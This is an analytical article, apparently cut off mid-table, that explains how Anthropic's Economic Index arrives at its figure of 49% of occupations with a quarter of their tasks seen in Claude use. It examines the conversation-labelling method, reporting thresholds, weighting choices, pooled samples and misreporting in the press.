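# Occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks seen in Claude use: the 49% figure in Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index

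## What Anthropic reported

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that in 49% of occupations, people had used its model, Claude, for at least a quarter of the tasks. It had reported 36% in February 2025. Both figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on which work tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic's researchers take a large sample of conversations, match each one to a task on a US government list, and count the occupations for which at least a quarter of the listed tasks have appeared.

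### The claim and its wordings

Anthropic (2026) published the 49% figure on 15 January 2026, in the fourth report of the series. "Combining across reports", Anthropic wrote, the jobs that "have seen AI usage" in a quarter or more of their tasks make up 49% of the total. A shorter post that accompanied the report included the same qualification ("Pooling data across reports") and tied the older 36% to the jobs "in our sample". The 49% is therefore calculated from the tasks seen in several reports together, while the 36% comes from one report's conversations. Some of the gap between them may come from the extra data rather than extra use.

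"Have seen AI usage" is a modest phrase too. All it requires is that conversations resembling those tasks took place.

The 49% figure does not show that nearly half of occupations now use AI for a quarter of their tasks, though both journalists and Anthropic have described the Index's results in similar terms. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations sheds light on AI's role*, described the 36% in the first report as professions that "now use AI" in a quarter or more of their tasks. Similar wording was already in the abstract of the first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which refers to "occupations using AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks. The body of the paper says that occupations "show usage", which is closer to what the researchers had measured. When Anthropic (2025) launched the Index,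 it wrote that about 4% of jobs "used AI" for three-quarters of their tasks. In the fifth report, of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the 49% but described the tasks as "performed using Claude". This wording suggests that Claude did the work, even though people may use Claude for only part of a task, as when a teacher discusses a lecture with Claude before giving it.

Press coverage in January 2026 presented the figure as a statement about what AI is able to do. Axios, in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), wrote that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" for a quarter of the tasks involved, and Euronews (2026) used the same phrase. The data do not support that reading because they are a record of past conversations. A task is counted when people bring it to Claude often enough, whether or not Claude does it well. A task that is not counted may be one that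 Claude could do but nobody asked it to.

Some coverage also misreported the numbers. Goldman (2026), in *Worried about AI taking your job?*, gave the new figure as 44% instead of 49% and attributed the 36% to "the last report", although it came from the first report, three issues earlier. Axios at first dated the 36% to three months before, then corrected the story. Euronews described the change as "13 per cent", but it is 13 percentage points, a relative rise of about 36%. eWeek, in *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy*, had already described the first report's 36% as a share "of users", but it is a share of occupations.

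An occupation in this research is a category in a database, and Anthropic counts each category once, however many people work in it. According to its launch post, office and administrative support accounted for 12.2% of US workers, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.3%, yet one clerical occupation and one farming occupation count equally toward the 49%. The occupations behind the figure could employ well over or well under half of the workforce. Anthropic often writes "jobs" for "occupations", which obscures this, since most readers will take 49% of jobs to mean 49% of the positions that people hold.

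The count also leaves out how much time workers spend on each task. According to the January 2026 report, only two of the nine tasks that the database lists for data entry workers showed up in Claude use. That is 22%, just below the 25% cut-off used for both headline figures. Yet one of the two, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up more of these workers' time than any other task.

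Handa and colleagues gave physical therapists as an example of an occupation with exactly a quarter of its tasks seen in Claude use. They found conversations that matched the therapists' research and patient-education tasks, but almost none that matched hands-on treatment. This does not show that physical therapists use AI for a quarter of their tasks, because the researchers did not ask any physical therapists, and patients or students could have started those conversations. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, noting that some questions on nutrition might come from dietitians but others probably come from people planning their own meals.

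### Anthropic, Claude and the Economic Index

Anthropic describes itself on its economics team's page, *Economics*, as an AI safety and research company. It is a public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its legal form, and it sells access to Claude, a large language model that answers questions, writes, and produces computer code. Two main ways of using Claude matter here. Claude.ai is the app in which a person types a request and reads the reply. The API (application programming interface) lets a business build Claude into its own software, so that a program sends the requests and no one has to chat with Claude.

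Anthropic launched the Economic Index on 10 February 2025. The first paper's task and occupation results, including the 36%, came from one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai during the week of 16 to 23 December 2024. The paper left out business customers. The third report, in September 2025, added API data, which Anthropic presented as a view of how early-adopting businesses use AI. It also covered differences between countries and US states.

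The fourth report, the source of the 49%, combined a million Claude.ai conversations with a million API records, both from 13 to 20 November 2025. Its main addition was a set of basic measures, which Anthropic calls economic primitives, such as how complex a task is and whether Claude succeeds at it. The 49% figure takes up only a couple of sentences in the last chapter, where the researchers present it mainly to improve on it. It is based only on whether a task appeared in the data, so they propose a measure that also accounts for success and working time.

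Two more reports have followed. In the March 2026 report, which used conversations from 5 to 12 February, Anthropic called the 49% a "cumulative estimate" that had "barely changed" with the new data. By the sixth report, in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had replaced seven-day samples with daily samples of conversations. It had also begun to survey Claude users about their work, and could link about 9,700 sets of answers to the respondents' usage. It made these changes because people were increasingly using Claude for long tasks that it carries out largely alone, and chat transcripts no longer fully showed how Claude was used.

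Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Goldman that the company took up this research because AI is a general-purpose technology that will affect every job in some way. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the results because, as Axios noted, it benefits when users and investors see its technology as revolutionary. But Anthropic has records of what people ask Claude to do, which outsiders lack, and it publishes the aggregated data so that other researchers can rework them. Since Anthropic has described the figure both carefully and loosely, it makes sense to judge it by the method behind it.

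### Occupations and their tasks

The list of tasks comes from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation down into task statements. Each statement describes one piece of work in a sentence or so. The version that Handa and colleagues used had 19,530 statements.

The January 2026 report quotes several O*NET task statements for travel agents. "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages" and "Compute cost of travel and accommodations" had appeared in Claude use, while "Print or request transportation carrier tickets" and "Collect payment for transportation and accommodations" had not. The statements are broad. The first includes both planning a tour, which could take an afternoon or a fortnight, and selling it, which is a different skill, but it counts as a single task in the calculation of the 49%, just as printing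 tickets does.

Handa and colleagues trace the practice of dividing occupations into tasks to the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 argued for treating work as a collection of separate tasks, each of which a person or a machine might perform. Debugging code and cutting hair are examples of such tasks. A new technology usually takes over only some of a worker's tasks, and what happens to the job depends on the tasks that remain. Autor later showed that automating part of a job can raise demand for the human part when the two complement each other. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added that automation can also create new tasks.

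How AI changes the skill a job requires depends on which tasks are left to people. If Claude took over planning and pricing for travel agents, they would be left with issuing tickets and collecting payments, and the job would need less skill than it does now. Anthropic's researchers expect property managers' work to need more skill, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

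Different occupations also share tasks. In its launch post, Anthropic gave the example of recognising visual patterns, which designers, photographers, security screeners and radiologists all do. Working with tasks is also practical, because a conversation with Claude usually shows what someone wants done but often not what they do for a living.

Economists had used O*NET to study automation well before the Economic Index, mostly to make forecasts. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne trained a statistical model on 70 occupations to predict which other occupations computers could take over. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had people rate how well machine learning might perform 2,069 work activities, and Michael Webb compared the wording of job tasks with the wording of patents. Handa and colleagues instead started from what people had already asked an AI to do.

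The results share the weaknesses of O*NET, the database of occupational tasks they rely on. O*NET is slow to add new kinds of work, including any that AI itself creates, and no list could include every task in the economy. Many of its task statements are so general that similar ones appear under several occupations, which makes it hard to tell which occupation a conversation belongs to. It also describes American jobs, while India, Japan, the UK and South Korea are among the countries that use Claude.ai most.

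### From a conversation to the 49%

Anthropic randomly sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from a week in mid-November 2025. Claude then matched each conversation to the task statement that fit it best, without any researcher reading the conversation. For example, a request to plan a week in Lisbon and add up the cost of flights and hotels might be matched to the travel agents' task statement about tour packages.

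A task statement appears in the data only if at least 15 conversations from at least 5 different user accounts match it. This reporting threshold protects users' privacy and removes some statistical noise. A statement that meets the threshold is a covered task.

The researchers then calculate task coverage for travel agents by dividing the number of covered tasks by the number of task statements O*NET lists for the occupation, counting each statement equally. Travel agents meet the threshold if their coverage is 25% or more. Repeating this for every occupation gives the share that meet it. The February 2025 calculation ended at this step, with a result of 36%.

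Anthropic calculated the 49% figure by pooling the tasks seen across its reports. An occupation could therefore count if at least a quarter of its tasks appeared across the combined samples, even if no single week of conversations included that many.

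## How conversations are matched to job tasks

Whether a task counts as covered depends on how Claude labels conversations. Handa and colleagues published the labelling procedure, including the prompts, in the appendices to the first Economic Index paper. Claude first sets aside conversations unrelated to any occupation. It then matches each remaining conversation to one O*NET task statement. O*NET has too many statements to consider at once, so Claude works down a tree of categories to pick one.

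### Clio

The labelling runs inside Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude reads them instead, and analysts see only aggregate results. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons for building the system: people share sensitive personal and business information with Claude, some of what they write could distress a reviewer, and they send millions of messages a day. Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio to Google Trends, which shows patterns in what people search for.

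Clio normally extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, language or number of turns. It then groups similar conversations into clusters, and Claude writes a title and summary for each cluster. For the Economic Index, Handa and colleagues used O*NET's task statements in place of the clusters, so the groups were set before anyone looked at the conversations. Claude then assigned each conversation to one of them.

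Clio protects privacy in four ways. Claude leaves private information out when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model audits the cluster summaries and removes those that still contain private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an independent paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, reports that the auditing model grades each summary from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names.

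Of the privacy protections, the minimum cluster size matters most for the 49% figure. The Economic Index applies it as a reporting threshold, which is designed largely for privacy but also determines which tasks count as covered.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chat transcripts in several languages, whose topics they knew because they had generated the transcripts from a list. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify a conversation's broad topic, but weaker evidence that the Economic Index matches conversations to the right tasks, because there Claude has to choose among thousands of narrow task statements, and real conversations may wander between subjects in a way that generated ones do not.

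### The screening question

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Claude model, screens a conversation by answering the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The only allowed answers are "Yes" and "No".

The prompt does not define an occupational task, and the word "possibly" makes a "Yes" more likely. The question concerns the kind of task, regardless of who is asking. A hobbyist's conversation about building a share-trading program can pass the screen because financial analysts also develop trading strategies.

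Leniency makes sense here because a wrong "No" permanently removes a conversation, along with any evidence in it that people use Claude for that task. But a wrong "Yes" may give a casual chat a task label, since the next prompt requires Claude to choose one of the listed options. Handa and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the screening question, so it is not clear how often either mistake occurs.

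### Why the task list needs a tree

O*NET has 19,530 task statements, too many to fit in Claude's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Handa and colleagues therefore arranged the statements in a tree, so that Claude could choose a broad category first and then narrow it down. The idea came from older language models by Morin and Bengio (2005) and Mnih and Hinton (2008), which use a similar hierarchy to avoid comparing every word in a vocabulary.

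The researchers built the tree from the bottom up. A small language model first converted each task statement into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the statement's meaning. Statements with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a standard clustering method (k-means) could group the statements into neighbourhoods. The researchers set the number of neighbourhoods so that each would average 40 statements, few enough for Claude to read together.

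Claude then read each neighbourhood and proposed broader tasks as parents for its statements. It also saw the nearest statements outside the neighbourhood, so that tasks near a boundary would get neither too much nor too little weight. Some proposals overlapped because Claude worked on one neighbourhood at a time, so it next merged the duplicates across the whole set.

After that, Claude assigned every statement to the parent that fitted it best. The researchers shuffled the list of parents each time to keep their order from influencing the choice. Finally, Claude renamed each parent to suit the statements assigned to it. The neighbourhoods were only a temporary aid, so two statements from the same neighbourhood could end up under different parents.

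The researchers repeated the process on the parents to produce the top level of the tree. The finished tree has 12 top-level tasks, 474 middle-level tasks and the 19,530 O*NET statements at the bottom. The researchers aimed to shrink each level by about the same factor. On average, each top-level task has about 40 middle-level tasks under it, and each middle-level task has about 41 O*NET statements.

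Claude, not the Department of Labor, created the two upper levels of the tree. O*NET lists tasks by occupation, whereas the tree groups them by the kind of work involved, so task statements from different occupations can appear in the same group. Claude chooses a statement based on what it describes, and the researchers then look up which occupations list it.

### From a conversation to one label

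In the earlier example, someone asks Claude to plan a week in Lisbon and add up the cost of flights and hotels. Haiku answers "Yes", because travel agents do this kind of work. Claude then chooses from the 12 top-level tasks, perhaps the one for business management, finance and customer service. Under that heading it chooses a middle-level task, perhaps one about arranging travel (a plausible but hypothetical name). The last list consists of O*NET statements, including the travel agents' statements about tour packages and computing travel costs.

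Both statements fit, but Claude is prompted to pick "the single-most pertinent one". If it picks the statement about tour packages, the conversation isn't counted under computing costs, even though Claude did both tasks.

At each level, Claude writes up to four sentences of reasoning before it answers, and it must copy its chosen option exactly. It must identify the task the assistant performed, which may be only part of what the user was working on. Across all levels, it considers about 93 options on average instead of 19,530.

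The procedure has no step for going back to change an earlier choice. If Claude had started by choosing a category for creative and cultural work, the travel agents' task statements might no longer have been available, and it would have had to settle for the best option in that branch, perhaps one about writing guidebooks.

Handa and colleagues also had Claude assign up to three tasks to each conversation. They found the results "qualitatively similar" and used single labels for simplicity. They give no figures for the three-label version, so it is hard to tell whether the 36% would have changed. Broad results, such as the large share of conversations about coding, could stay much the same while rarely matched statements gained conversations. With three labels, the Lisbon conversation could count toward both travel agent statements. Some statements that had fallen short of 15 conversations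 would probably reach that number, which would raise task coverage without any additional use of Claude.

### The human check

To test the labelling, the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand. They followed each conversation's path through the tree and judged whether the label at each level was acceptable. They accepted 95.3% of the labels at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% (129 of 150) at the bottom, where the labels are O*NET statements. The 86% figure is the relevant one because only the bottom level counts toward task coverage.

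The score is respectable for a choice among nearly 20,000 options, but there are several reasons not to apply it directly to the 49%. One is that the team used conversations on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows researchers to read those. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary conversations, though they considered them a better test than public datasets. People may be more likely to send feedback when an answer is very good or very bad, and it is not obvious whether such conversations are easier or harder to label.

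The standard for task labels was also fairly lenient, since a label only had to be acceptable. When the same team checked Claude's labels for how people collaborate with it, each label had to be the best one available, and 90.7% passed. The looser standard is understandable when several task statements could fit a conversation, but those statements may belong to different occupations. A label can therefore pass the check and still credit an occupation that has little to do with the conversation.

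The sample is also small. Even if the 150 conversations were chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. The sample could also test at most 150 of the 19,530 statements, and probably tested far fewer, because so many conversations are about the same few tasks.

This last point matters more than the margin of error because the check estimates how often Claude labels a typical conversation acceptably, and typical conversations involve common tasks. Task coverage depends heavily on uncommon tasks that barely reach or barely miss the threshold of 15 conversations. A better test would check whether the conversations matched to those tasks belong there, but Handa and colleagues report no such test.

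### What labelling errors could do to task coverage

The human check did not measure how labelling errors affect task coverage, but arithmetic with the November 2025 sample shows that even a very low error rate could matter. Anthropic matched 34% of those million Claude.ai conversations, or about 340,000, to computer and mathematical tasks. If Claude gave one in 20,000 of them the same wrong label, a task statement for which nobody had actually used Claude, that statement would gain 17 false matches. It would then count as a covered task, as long as the matches came from at least five accounts.

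An error rate of one in 20,000 is 0.005%, far too low for a check of 150 conversations to detect. But errors this rare could still change an occupation's result. If an occupation has 20 task statements and four are covered, its task coverage is 20%. Wrongly counting one more task as covered raises that to 25%, and the occupation then counts toward the 49% figure.

If Claude labelled 99.9% of the coding conversations correctly, it would still get about 340 wrong. If those errors were spread across several hundred statements, no unused statement would get near 15 matches, so none would be wrongly counted as covered. But if they fell in groups of 15, they could turn as many as 22 unused statements into covered tasks.

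Matching errors seem likely to cluster to some extent, since a model that misreads one conversation will often misread similar ones in the same way. Many errors probably also fall close to the right answer, because a mistake at the last step of the tree selects another statement under the same parent. Occupations with tasks that resemble common uses of Claude, such as debugging, are therefore more likely to gain false matches than roofing or dental hygiene.

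Labelling errors can also hide real use. If a task had 16 genuine conversations and Claude labelled 86% of them correctly, about 14 would remain and the task would drop out of the data. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, could lose 14% of its conversations and still be covered, because it accounted for 6% of the sample, or about 60,000 conversations.

It is hard to say which kind of error has the larger effect. False matches could affect more tasks, because Anthropic saw a little over 3,000 tasks in the November 2025 Claude.ai sample, leaving roughly 16,000 that could be added by mistake. But many of those describe physical work that conversations with Claude rarely resemble. Outsiders can't tell how many real tasks fall just below the reporting threshold, because Anthropic leaves them out of the published data.

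### Vague, overlapping and missing task statements

Some of the difficulty would remain even with a more careful labeller, because O*NET itself lists some tasks that overlap. Handa and colleagues give the example of one task for diagnosing and resolving hardware, software and network problems and another for carrying out initial debugging by reviewing configuration files, logs or code. They consider the two "functionally very similar". If someone pastes an error log into Claude and asks what went wrong, either label would be reasonable.

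When statements overlap like this, task coverage depends partly on how Claude divides the conversations between them. Suppose 24 conversations fit both statements equally well. If Claude splits them evenly, each statement gets 12 and neither is covered. If Claude consistently picks one statement, that one is covered. With 40 conversations and an even split, both are covered, even though the conversations are all about one kind of work.

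Handa and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a different method, which gives some idea of how stable the results are. They used Clio to group about 2.8 million conversations from late November to mid-December 2024 into clusters, then matched each cluster to a task statement. The table shows the correlation between the amounts of use found this way and those found by labelling conversations one by one, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The researchers tried several cluster sizes, and the table gives the lowest correlations.

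| What they compared | Correlation of amounts (Pearson) | Correlation of rankings (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Individual occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Individual tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The low task correlations do not measure how often Claude gets a label wrong, because the two methods also differed in other ways. Each cluster gets only one label, so any rarer tasks inside it are not counted. The two samples covered different dates, and the cluster version skipped the screening question and left out conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as abusive or harmful. Handa and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to overlapping statements and to conversations that involve several tasks, and they conclude that the cluster method is still reliable for broad occupational trends.

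That seems fair for a finding such as the large share of use that goes to computing. The 36% and 49% figures need stronger support because they depend on which particular task statements appear in the data, and the two methods agreed least at that level. Some of the errors will cancel out when Claude mixes up two statements from the same occupation, since the number of covered tasks may stay the same, but errors between occupations will not.

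A vague task statement can cover very different work. Anthropic pointed out in its January 2026 report that a debugging task could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. Both would receive the same label, and 15 conversations of either kind would be enough to count the task as covered. Handa and colleagues note that someone who asks how to make a basic omelette is not doing a chef's work, but the conversation may still count toward a chef's task. They warn that their method may therefore overestimate use.

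Other activities have no suitable task statement. Claude then tends to pick the nearest one, so new kinds of work are counted as old ones. Handa and colleagues expect this to cause some labelling error however good the model becomes. The list is also tied to one edition of O*NET, which Anthropic identifies as version 20.1 in its documentation for the September 2025 report.

### Documented changes since the first paper

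For the January 2026 report, Anthropic switched the model that labels conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such changes usually have modest effects.

Some conversations in the published data now have no assigned task. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release lists two values for these cases. "None" means that no task was selected, and "not_classified" covers data that the privacy filter removed or that could not be classified. The September 2025 documentation has the same two values. The prompt in the first paper does not mention that Claude can choose no task, so the later procedure may make Claude less likely to match a conversation to a task statement that fits poorly.

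The material that Claude labels has changed more clearly, because the Index now includes API records. Each record contains one request and one response. Some come from the middle of a longer exchange, but the data doesn't link them to the earlier messages, so Claude has less context for choosing a task than it has with a full chat.

According to the March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits a piece of work into smaller API calls, which then receive separate task labels. Fixing a bug in one long chat adds one conversation to one task statement, while the same fix in Claude Code could add records to several. Comparing the number of covered tasks in API data and Claude.ai data is therefore risky, even if Claude labels every record correctly.

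For the June 2026 report, Anthropic added a classifier that identifies what a conversation produced, using more than 30 categories such as explanations, documents and apps. It found at least one of these outputs in 93% of conversations in the Claude app and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks. Combined with the task label, this could help with vague task statements by distinguishing a conversation that produces a working app from one that explains a single line of code. Anthropic describes other changes in method in a separate appendix.

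## How covered tasks become a share of occupations

Once Claude has labelled the sampled conversations, the rest of the calculation is counting and division. Task statements that pass the reporting threshold of 15 conversations from 5 accounts are covered, and two divisions then produce the headline figure:

- Task coverage of an occupation = its covered tasks ÷ all the tasks O*NET lists for it
- Headline figure = occupations with task coverage of 25% or more ÷ all occupations

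The second division uses only whether each occupation's share of covered tasks, from the first division, is at least 25%. An occupation with 26% of its tasks covered adds one to the count, the same as an occupation with 90%, while one with 24% adds nothing.

### The reporting threshold

The threshold of 15 conversations in a sample of one million is about one in 67,000. Anthropic draws the sample from a larger pool, so a task that just reaches the threshold probably came up more than 15 times that week, with the exact number depending on total use. Because the sample size is fixed, a task needs a minimum share of all conversations to count, rather than a minimum number. If everyone used Claude twice as often for the same mix of tasks, task coverage would hardly change.

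Chance affects whether a task near the 15-conversation threshold counts as covered. If conversations enter the sample independently, a task that averages 15 conversations per sample would fall short almost half the time. A task that averages 10 would still pass in about one sample in 12, and a task that averages 20 would fail in about one in ten.

Anthropic often requires more than 15 conversations per task for other uses of the data. In the January 2026 report, it required at least 100 when comparing tasks on measures such as success rate, to reduce measurement error, and 200 when estimating AI's effect on productivity. Lowering the 200 requirement to 15 would have raised the estimate of extra US labour productivity growth from 1.8 to roughly 5 percentage points a year, simply because many more tasks would have counted.

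Anthropic counted every task with at least 15 conversations toward task coverage. This threshold is defensible because showing that people bring a task to Claude at all takes less data than estimating how often Claude succeeds at it. But the productivity example suggests that a great many tasks have between 15 and 200 conversations, and each counts fully toward an occupation's task coverage. A higher threshold would lower both the 36% and the 49%, though neither the first paper nor the January 2026 report shows by how much.

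### Crossing the quarter mark

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, four of which are covered, and a fifth task has 14 matching conversations. One more conversation for that task raises the occupation's task coverage from 20% to 25%, as long as the 15 conversations come from at least five accounts, and the occupation then counts toward the headline figure. If people later start using Claude for the other 15 tasks, the headline figure stays the same.

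The number of conversations makes no difference beyond the threshold. The table compares two invented occupations with 20 tasks each.

| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered tasks | 4 | 5 |
| Conversations per covered task | 50,000 | 15 |
| Total conversations for those tasks | 200,000 | 75 |
| Task coverage | 20% | 25% |
| Counts toward the headline figure | No | Yes |

Occupation A accounts for a fifth of the sample but has less than a quarter of its tasks covered, while occupation B reaches a quarter with 75 conversations. Those 75 could all come from the same five people, because the minimum number of accounts applies to each task separately. Few real occupations will look like either of these, but the example shows how little use the measure requires. It measures how widely use is spread across an occupation's tasks and barely reflects how heavy that use is.

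Whether an occupation counts also depends on the length of its task list. At least a quarter of its tasks must be covered, so an occupation with eight tasks needs two covered and one with nine needs three. Data entry workers have two of their nine tasks covered, one short of the threshold. If O*NET combined two of their uncovered tasks into one, they would have two of eight covered and would count, even if Claude use stayed the same.

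### The full curve in the first paper

The 36% figure is one point on a curve. Handa and colleagues calculated the share of occupations with at least a given fraction of their tasks covered, and reported four points on the curve. For three of these points, they also named an occupation exactly at the cut-off.

| Minimum task coverage | Share of occupations | Occupation at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
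| 10% | about 57% | |
| 25% | about 36% | Physical therapists |
| 50% | about 11% | Marketing managers |
| 75% | about 4% | Foreign language and literature teachers |

The physical therapists' uncovered tasks included hands-on treatment and teaching patients how to continue their care at home. Claude conversations matched marketing managers' work on market research and strategy, but not consulting on product specifications or coordinating trade shows. The language teachers' covered tasks included planning course content and working with colleagues on teaching issues, but not writing grant proposals or keeping student records.

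Claude could help draft a grant proposal in December 2024, and Anthropic's January 2026 report listed grant writing among the tasks that AI covers in several teaching professions.

Subtracting each point on the curve from the one before it shows how occupations were distributed. About 43% had less than a tenth of their tasks covered, and another 21% had between a tenth and a quarter. Of the 36% with at least a quarter covered, roughly seven in ten had less than half covered. These figures support Handa and colleagues' conclusion that deep use across most of an occupation's tasks was still rare.

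The share of occupations counted depends heavily on the cut-off. The same conversations would give a share of more than half with a cut-off of 10% of tasks, and one in nine with a cut-off of 50%. Nothing in particular changes in an occupation when it passes 25%. Handa and colleagues published the share at every cut-off, but their abstract gives only the 36% figure for the 25% cut-off, which Anthropic later updated.

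The share of occupations that reach the quarter mark depends on how the covered tasks are distributed. That is why 36% of occupations could reach it even though, as Handa and colleagues report, fewer than 20% of all O*NET tasks appeared in the data. Suppose three occupations have 20 tasks each, and 11 of the 60 tasks, or 18%, are covered. Two of the three occupations reach the quarter mark if they have five, five and one covered tasks, but none does if they have four, four and three.

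Anthropic's January 2026 report updated only the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered. It repeated the first paper's 4% for occupations with three-quarters of their tasks covered, but gave no new figures for the 10%, 50% or 75% cut-offs. It also plotted task coverage for individual occupations, and some had almost all of their tasks covered, but it gave no total for such occupations.

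Without the missing points, readers cannot tell from the 49% whether many occupations moved from just under a quarter of their tasks to just over, with little change elsewhere, or whether Claude use also grew in occupations already past a quarter, which would not affect the figure. Slightly more than half of occupations still fall short of a quarter, even after Anthropic combines the samples.

Outsiders can calculate the other points on the curve for a single sample. Anthropic's documentation for the January 2026 data lists the number of conversations for each O*NET task, but no variable for an occupation's task coverage. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the online collection that holds the data, includes a file of O*NET task statements alongside the task percentages from the first two reports. Matching the covered tasks to these statements gives each occupation's task coverage, from which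 the whole curve can be calculated.

### Occupations count equally

The share of occupations that meet the threshold can differ widely from the share of workers employed in them. Suppose an economy has four occupations, with 10,000, 20,000, 70,000 and 900,000 workers. If two of them have at least a quarter of their tasks seen in Claude use, the headline figure is 50% of occupations. Those two occupations employ 3% of workers if they are the two smallest and 97% if they are the two largest.

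Because each occupation counts once, the result also depends on how finely O*NET divides the workforce. O*NET has separate categories for managers of geothermal, biofuels, biomass and hydroelectric production, but a single category for general and operations managers, who work in almost every industry. If all four energy categories reached the 25% threshold, they would add four times as much to the headline figure as the general managers could.

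The share of workers in these occupations could be higher or lower than 49%. In May 2023 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 13.2 million jobs in preparing and serving food and 1.4 million in the life, physical and social sciences, yet the sciences have more occupational categories. Scientific work is well represented in Claude use and restaurant work is not, which suggests that counting workers would lower the figure. But office and administrative support had about 18.5 million jobs, and many of its tasks involve documents and data that people can easily bring to Claude, which could raise the figure.

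Handa and colleagues compared a share of occupations with a share of workers. They found that 57% of occupations had at least 10% of their tasks covered. A 2023 forecast by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues held that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of 80% of US workers, so Handa and colleagues described current adoption as lower than predicted. Some or all of the gap could come from counting occupations instead of workers.

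To get a share of workers, Anthropic would need to divide employment in the occupations that reach the one-quarter threshold by total employment. That share still would not show how many workers use Claude, because it would count everyone in those occupations, including people who have never used it.

Neither the first paper nor the January 2026 report gives the total number of occupations in the calculation. In a March 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic wrote that O*NET lists tasks for around 800 unique occupations. If the 49% is based on a similar total, it represents about 390 occupations, compared with about 290 for the original 36%, and each occupation adds roughly an eighth of a percentage point. The total could be higher if Anthropic counts all of O*NET's more specialised categories separately. The first paper names at least one of these, bioinformatics technicians.

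### Tasks count equally

Task coverage doesn't account for how long tasks take, so a quarter of an occupation's tasks can fill very different shares of its working time. If five of an occupation's 20 tasks are covered, its coverage is 25% whether those five take up two hours of a 40-hour week (5% of working time) or 30 hours (75%).

An occupation's task list can include tasks that some of its workers never do, so O*NET's survey asks workers whether they perform a task before asking how often. The list for physical therapists includes research, for example, so Claude conversations about research raise the occupation's task coverage, even though some physical therapists may do no research. A task that few workers perform can also lower coverage, because it makes the list longer even if nobody brings it to Claude.

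Weighting tasks equally is simple and avoids estimating how long each one takes. But it means an occupation reaches the quarter mark when a quarter of its listed tasks are covered, whatever share of the job those tasks make up.

### Tasks that several occupations share

Some O*NET tasks appear under more than one occupation. When Handa and colleagues measured how much Claude use each occupation accounted for, they divided a shared task's conversations equally among its occupations. If three occupations share a task with 30 conversations, each gets 10. Otherwise the total would count those conversations three times.

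Task coverage instead appears to count the task in full for each occupation. The researchers apply the reporting threshold to all the conversations about a task before linking tasks to occupations. In this example, the task passes because it has 30 conversations, even though each occupation's share is only 10. Handa and colleagues then measured the fraction of each occupation's tasks that had appeared in the data, and by that definition a task that has appeared for one of the three occupations has appeared for all of them.

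O*NET lists many of the same tasks for university teachers in different subjects, including collaborating with colleagues on teaching issues. The 75% figure for language teachers is also hard to explain if each subject received only a fraction of the credit for these shared tasks.

The code that Anthropic released with the first paper is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it. To calculate each occupation's share of use, the code links each task to every occupation that lists it and divides the task's percentage of conversations by the number of those occupations. It has no step that calculates task coverage, so full credit is a strong inference rather than a documented rule.

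The same code treats two occupations as sharing a task only if O*NET uses the same sentence for both, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. If O*NET describes the same work in different words, a conversation matched to one task doesn't count toward the other. Similar occupations can therefore differ in coverage because of how O*NET worded their tasks.

A covered task counts in full for every occupation that lists it, so a few conversations can bring several occupations up to the quarter mark at once. O*NET has more than 30 categories of university teacher, divided by subject. Suppose 30 of them were each one task short of the mark and all listed the same uncovered task. Fifteen conversations about that task would bring all 30 up to the mark, even if they all came from chemistry lecturers. With around 800 occupations in total, the headline figure would rise by almost four percentage points.

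Real occupations are unlikely to line up that neatly, because their task lists differ in length and in how many tasks are already covered. But related occupations will still tend to reach the one-quarter threshold together. Many of the roughly 390 occupations behind the 49% may have reached it because of the same conversations, so they are not independent evidence that AI use has spread.

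## What the rise from 36% to 49% measures

Handa and colleagues calculated the 36% from one week's conversations. The 49% comes from several samples taken over eleven months, and a task counts if it passed the reporting threshold in any of them. Because each task had more chances to be counted, the second figure would almost certainly have been above 36% even if people had kept using Claude exactly as before.

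Anthropic introduced the 49% figure in January 2026 with the statement that "task coverage is increasing". Coverage may well be increasing, but comparing a pooled figure with a single-sample figure cannot establish that.

### The samples behind the two figures

By January 2026 Anthropic had analysed four samples of Claude.ai conversations for the Economic Index, and it took another in February 2026.

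| Report | Sample dates | Claude.ai conversations | API records | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 | 1 million (Free and Pro) | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February–March 2025 | 1 million (Free and Pro) | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
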